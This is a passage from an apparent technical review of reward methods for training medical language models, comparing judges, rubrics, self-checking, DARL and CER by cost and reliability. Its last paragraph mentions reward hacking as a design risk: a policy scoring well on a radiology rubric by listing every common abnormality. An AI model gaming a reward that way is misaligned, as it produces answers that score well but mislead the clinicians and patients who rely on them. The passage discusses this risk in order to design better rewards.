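| DARL | short or medium, with several wordings | a reliable reference | about one probability calculation |
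| Self-checking | requests with separate, clear requirements | a checklist and labelled verdicts | 48 verdicts |

Self-checking would take almost 25 million verdicts for a run the size of MediX-R1's. Grading with a rubric takes far less compute if the judge returns all its verdicts in one call, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also shorten the rubric. Wang and colleagues removed the criteria that ORBIT's starting model already met at least three quarters of the time, which cut the number of criteria by 42% and barely changed the final score (19.9 instead of 20.2).

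For short medical answers with a trustworthy reference, none of these methods has yet shown a large enough advantage to justify replacing a judge. CER is worth trying where the available judges lack knowledge of the field. If the reference is wrong or is only one of several good answers, the rewards from CER and DARL are flawed too, and a rubric that accepts any of the good answers is a better choice.

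Radiology reports are a promising use for rubrics because the radiologist's text can supply the criteria. Each finding the radiologist reports could become a positive criterion, and each one the radiologist rules out a negative criterion. With equal weights, the five sampled reports in the earlier example would earn seven, six, five, three and two points, so GRPO could rank them. The rubric would also need a penalty for findings the radiologist never mentioned, because otherwise the policy could score well by listing every common abnormality.
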